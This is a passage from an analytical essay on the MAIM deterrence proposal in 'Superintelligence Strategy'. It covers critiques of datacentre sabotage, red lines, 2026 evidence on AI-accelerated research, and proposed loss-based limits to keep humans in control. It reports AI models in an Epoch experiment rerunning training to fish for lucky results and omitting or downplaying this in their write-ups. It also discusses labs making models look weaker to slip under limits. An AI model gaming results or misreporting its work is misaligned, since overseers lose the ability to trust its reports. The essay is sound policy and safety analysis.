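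They are right that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race. But this doesn't show that deterrence can work when visibility is poor, and a declared policy of sabotage could make nervous governments quicker to act. Their reply also doesn't resolve the circularity Abecassis pointed out. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the paper offered a better answer, that a state could threaten any project that tries to build a large datacentre underground. Satellites can spot excavation, so this threat needs no prior inspection. But it doesn't address algorithms that make an ordinary datacentre far more powerful.

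### How much would sabotage achieve, and at what risk of war?

Mowshowitz took the paper to mean that a well-resourced sabotage campaign would delay development by some months. He was not sure that it would, or that a few months would be worth much. Developers keep backups, and as AIs take over more of the work and the checking, a human saboteur inside the company will find it harder to do damage unnoticed.

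Abecassis argued that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good copy. A cyberattack might destroy hardware, but the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those within its reach. AI chips are spread across many sites and differ in design, and their operators can switch off the power when an attack begins. In the war games he had seen, which he acknowledged were a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

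Missiles would do more damage, but by Mazarr's later account, the RAND commentators thought that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney added that the victim could deter the saboteur. The US government's 2018 nuclear policy review indicated that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

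In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence. They argue that racing is in no country's interest, and they include deterrence among the alternatives as something "deserving further scrutiny", because it could buy time for safety research. They expect governments to guard important projects more closely, and think the projects may use large numbers of AIs to find and repair their own security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, a state that still wants to deter its rival can threaten only missile strikes, and they warn that a mistaken belief about what one datacentre was doing could then lead to nuclear war. They also expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make giant datacentres unnecessary, so deterrence would slow AI progress only for a time.

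Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the strategy paper's point that large datacentres are exposed and slow to protect. They argued that a developer would fall behind its competitors while it strengthened its defences, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They aimed only to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until governments could build a system based on verification.

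This reply largely succeeds for the near term, because a rival that can repeatedly delay a project by months has real leverage. The claim about chip supplies is the best answer to the complaint that sabotage gains too little time, although for China, disrupting those supplies would probably mean blockading Taiwan, a grave step towards war. The reply does not solve the problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects, but the companies have to protect themselves against criminals and terrorists anyway, and the same measures make covert sabotage harder.

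### Does the threat deter if stopping costs as much as sabotage?

If sabotage always worked, a state would lose its superintelligence programme whether it gave up or continued. Rehman and colleagues wrote, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If so, a government might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

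Invented numbers make the objection easier to test. Suppose success in the race is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage works 90% of the time. The state then has a 10% chance of winning 100, which is worth 10. If sabotage also causes a further loss of 5, beyond the loss of the programme, the state must subtract 90% of 5, or 4.5. Racing is then worth 5.5, so the state races. If the further loss is 20, racing is worth 10 − 18 = −8, so the state stops. The table gives the value of racing for other invented combinations.

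| Chance that sabotage works | No extra cost | Extra cost of 5 | Extra cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 47.5 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.5 | −8 |
| 99% | 1 | −3.95 | −18.8 |

The RAND objection corresponds to the column with no extra loss, where racing beats stopping however reliable the sabotage is. To answer it, Hendrycks and Khoja must show that a state that races and fails ends up worse off than one that never tried. With the prize worth 100, this extra loss must exceed about 11 to deter racing if sabotage is 90% reliable, and 100 if it is 50% reliable.

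They must also show that a state that stops can trust its rival to stop too. If a state fears its rival will carry on, stopping might be worth −10 to it rather than 0. It would then race even when racing is worth −8.

Abecassis made a related point using the distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt it in other ways. Sabotaging an AI project is deterrence by denial, and he doubted that it could be reliable enough against a government that believed its survival was at stake. To add punishment, the saboteur would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is more likely to lead to war. He allowed that a high chance of failure might deter cautious leaders even when the average outcome favoured racing.

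Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state's rivals would escalate gradually and reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, which would push the state towards safer ones. It would also have to spend heavily on protection. If it shut out inspectors and refused to negotiate, everyone would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja did not believe that a state expecting all this would race regardless of the consequences.

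The argument about safer methods is the best part of the reply. A fairly weak threat can change how a state builds AI even if it can't make the state give up. In the illustration, racing is worth 5.5 when the extra loss is 5, so the threat doesn't make the state stop. But if slow, supervised development that nobody sabotages is worth 6, the state will choose that instead.

The argument about the cost of protection is less convincing, because protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. If a state spent 8 on protection and cut the success rate of sabotage from 90% to 70%, racing would be worth 30 − 3.5 − 8 = 18.5, more than three times as much as before. Protection would deter the state from racing only if it provoked a harsher response. Most of the state's extra losses therefore have to come from the "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify. If those steps include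 attacks on non-AI targets, the scheme depends on the kind of punishment that Abecassis warned about.

### Is it anything like nuclear deterrence?

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive and reach their targets. Owners rarely lose control of their nuclear weapons, and both sides understand all of this. They judged that MAIM lacked the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and that the other three conditions were doubtful.

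Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel with MAD a teaching aid. MAD depends on retaliation, they argued, whereas under MAIM a state acts beforehand to stop a project, much as the United States had acted against Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who attacked it, because the risk of losing the project is a deterrent whoever the attacker is.

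This answers several items on the list. Wildeford and Delaney had written partly about attacks that AIs carry out, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. But attribution still matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow, because they want the early steps of the escalation ladder to work as warnings, and sabotage doesn't warn a developer that blames the failed training run on bad luck.

The reply also makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring. A government that can still retaliate after an attack can wait, but one that relies on pre-emption has to act before its rival succeeds. Mazarr makes this criticism when he writes that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Iran is a poor guide to how such a policy would work between great powers, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

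### Where is the red line?

A recursion is the clearest red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors offered, but Abecassis objected that it is about the latest red line possible. By the time thousands of AIs are doing research on their own, a decisive advantage may be close, and some forecasters think the remaining progress could happen too quickly for a foreign government to notice and respond. Arnold mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fast scenario, in which that progress takes minutes, hours or days.

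A state could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Companies already use AI to help with AI research, and the share of the work it does is rising gradually. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, would put much ordinary progress over the line, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

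Hendrycks and Khoja replied that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. If that proved wrong, states could agree on earlier lines and use inspections to enforce them. They also argued that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable", even though those laws don't spell out every case.

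They are right that a threat can be vague and still deter. But the power grid example is vague only about when America would use nuclear weapons. Everyone would know that the power had failed. Abecassis's own example, Taiwan, is similar, because Washington is deliberately unclear about how it would respond to an invasion, but an invasion would be unmistakable. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a forbidden recursion has taken place. The generals' threat also supports Wildeford and Delaney, since a warning that deters attacks on the power grid might equally deter Chinese sabotage of American datacentres.

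"Months to years" covers very different situations. A government might manage to detect a recursion, argue about it and act within two years, but two months would be very tight, and the evidence would probably be incomplete. Abecassis preferred to set the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacentres, which outsiders can monitor much more easily. This would delay many of the benefits of advanced AI that the strategy paper was meant to preserve. Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback of earlier red lines is a move towards his position, but they don't say how much of this delay they would accept.

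### Who is the aggressor?

The RAND commentators called the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally, and that a rival threatening to stop it is defending itself. Even that state's allies would have reason for alarm, they argued, because recursive AI development that escaped control would endanger them too.

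This argument is persuasive if a government really is close to a monopoly on superintelligence and intends to use it, since few people would expect its rivals to wait until they were helpless. But the builder will usually describe its project as defensive, or as commercial research into medicine and software, and may be telling the truth. Many of the leading projects belong to private companies, whose governments may not have decided on any bid for dominance. Each side can therefore sincerely believe that the other started the conflict.

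Hendrycks and Khoja expected governments to justify sabotage easily once security experts understood the stakes. They may be right about domestic opinion, since people tend to accept their own government's account of a threat. But other countries would want evidence that the target was a bid for dominance, and the saboteur would often have only secret intelligence from a project it had just disrupted.

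## October 2025 to December 2026: how the paper's assumptions have held up

Much of the 2025 debate rested on guesses about how soon AI would take over AI research and how much of this a rival could see. Better evidence became available in late 2026. Most of it comes from people studying AI progress or company safety rather than deterrence, so any conclusions about MAIM drawn from it are inferences.

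### How close is an intelligence recursion?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to internal training data, test scores for unreleased models, and staff. METR's main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

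Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic itself wrote, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

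Cotra also estimated how much more work researchers must be getting done for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, and researchers directly improve only the methods. If each had been contributing one unit of progress a year, methods would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four, with compute still contributing one. Cotra settled on an estimate that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

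Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if experimental compute stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra put the current labour multiple at about ten, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

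This tenfold increase differs from the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which described research moving ten times faster overall. METR's central estimate for overall progress was a twofold speed-up, but that could quickly rise to tenfold if each speed-up helps to produce the next. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away, and Mowshowitz wrote the same about full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz added that the estimates could be wrong or that new bottlenecks could appear.

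The extrapolation fails if the acceleration had a cause that doesn't compound. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that jump, because agents were then too weak. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so a serious alternative explanation is that it was the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR may have had evidence against this, but the public version leaves out its reasons for crediting AI.

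A direct test of AI models as researchers gave much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The models had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results without help.

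OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still fell short of its results.

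Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called recent progress exceptionally fast. Their experiment covers one invention and a handful of models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

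Models do best where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks, it rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

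The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an analysis of METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

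These findings are compatible if AI is multiplying the output of human researchers who still choose the problems and check the results. That is not yet a recursion as the strategy paper defines it, which requires fully autonomous research. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

This middle position is awkward for MAIM. David Abecassis warned in 2025 that a state could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. If METR is right, Anthropic doubled its rate of progress in about a year without taking any single step that a foreign government could have called a violation.

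### What an outsider can see

The case for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* relied on large projects being easy to find. A big datacentre is still hard to hide, but its size doesn't reliably indicate how much progress the AI developer using it is making.

OpenAI supplied some of the best evidence for this in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

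*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the annual improvement rose from about 2% to about 14%.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that more compute explains only part of the change. The commenter notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter's leading hypothesis is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it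 had not been exploiting.

If the account is correct, a foreign analyst who counted OpenAI's chips would have overestimated its progress before 2026 and underestimated it afterwards. Arnold predicted this kind of mistake in 2025. Chip controls are also limited in what they can do, since they do not stop a developer from finding better uses for the chips it has.

The acceleration might be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

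Secrecy about models makes the problem worse. Peter Wildeford, who had argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, pointed out in November 2026 that companies have unreleased models stronger than anything they sell. He thinks the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. A government that relied on public releases would have outdated information.

The METR study offers some hope for inspections. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Superintelligence Strategy had proposed an AI inspector that would report only a yes or no, because inspections could leak such secrets. METR did something similar with human inspectors, who saw the sensitive data and freely published only their broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and nobody was going to attack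 a datacentre over the result. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's findings about an American company, particularly with most of the key evidence redacted.

### Washington adopts the word

Deterrence also requires governments to see a rival's superintelligence as a danger to their survival. In its public statements in autumn 2026, the Trump administration treated superintelligence mainly as an American achievement. On 29 September the president signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era.

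The same day, Trump and six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

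This undermines the cooperative half of the strategy paper, because neither inspections nor a jointly supervised project is likely while one of the two leading powers declines to work with the other on AI safety. The refusal is weaker evidence of whether Washington would attack a Chinese project, since a government that distrusts negotiation may prefer covert action. The new vocabulary also creates a small problem, because an American warning against building superintelligence has to define the term if every chatbot is "super intelligence".

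Governments may also know less than the companies do. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain METR's full report and backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. He said others could prevent a recursion by stopping the companies, or the companies could stop themselves.

### Could perplexity mark the red line?

By the end of November, the heads of two leading companies were proposing to slow down. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future", writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes their plan, under which AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.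 The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a yardstick in the post that disclosed the company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

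Loss has advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that changes gradually, and it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on loss could stop a project fairly early. That would partly answer Abecassis's objection that a red line at a recursion comes too late.

The main weakness is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from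 reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz noted that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more useful.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, so progress could jump once the limit rose. Under MAIM, a state could therefore respect the red line while becoming considerably more dangerous.

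Kaplan thinks the measure is also easy to game. A company facing a limit would benefit from making its model look weaker, and could do so by leaving some material out of pretraining and teaching it later. Even honest comparisons are difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total −ln(*p*) of 60. If one splits the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 40 shorter ones, their losses are 2 and 1.5, so the second model wrongly looks better.

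Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but companies would still differ in their training data. Mowshowitz thought this mattered little at first, since the trend within one company's models is already useful. That trend may be enough for a company pacing itself, but two hostile governments would need figures they could compare, from a test that neither had trained for.

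Measures of AI progress in 2026 also conflict. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a sharp acceleration, while two composite indices of capability, ECI and MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output. A state that defined its red line by perplexity could have seen a crisis that a rival using ECI did not.

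On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

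Both measures address the danger of uncontrolled recursion, which Superintelligence Strategy also aimed to prevent. They do less to reassure a nervous rival. Fourteen days gives a foreign government very little time to notice a new model, judge how dangerous it is and decide what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja had assumed that rivals would have months or years. If the better security keeps out foreign spies as well as criminals, it will also remove some of the visibility that Superintelligence Strategy relied on to keep the peace.
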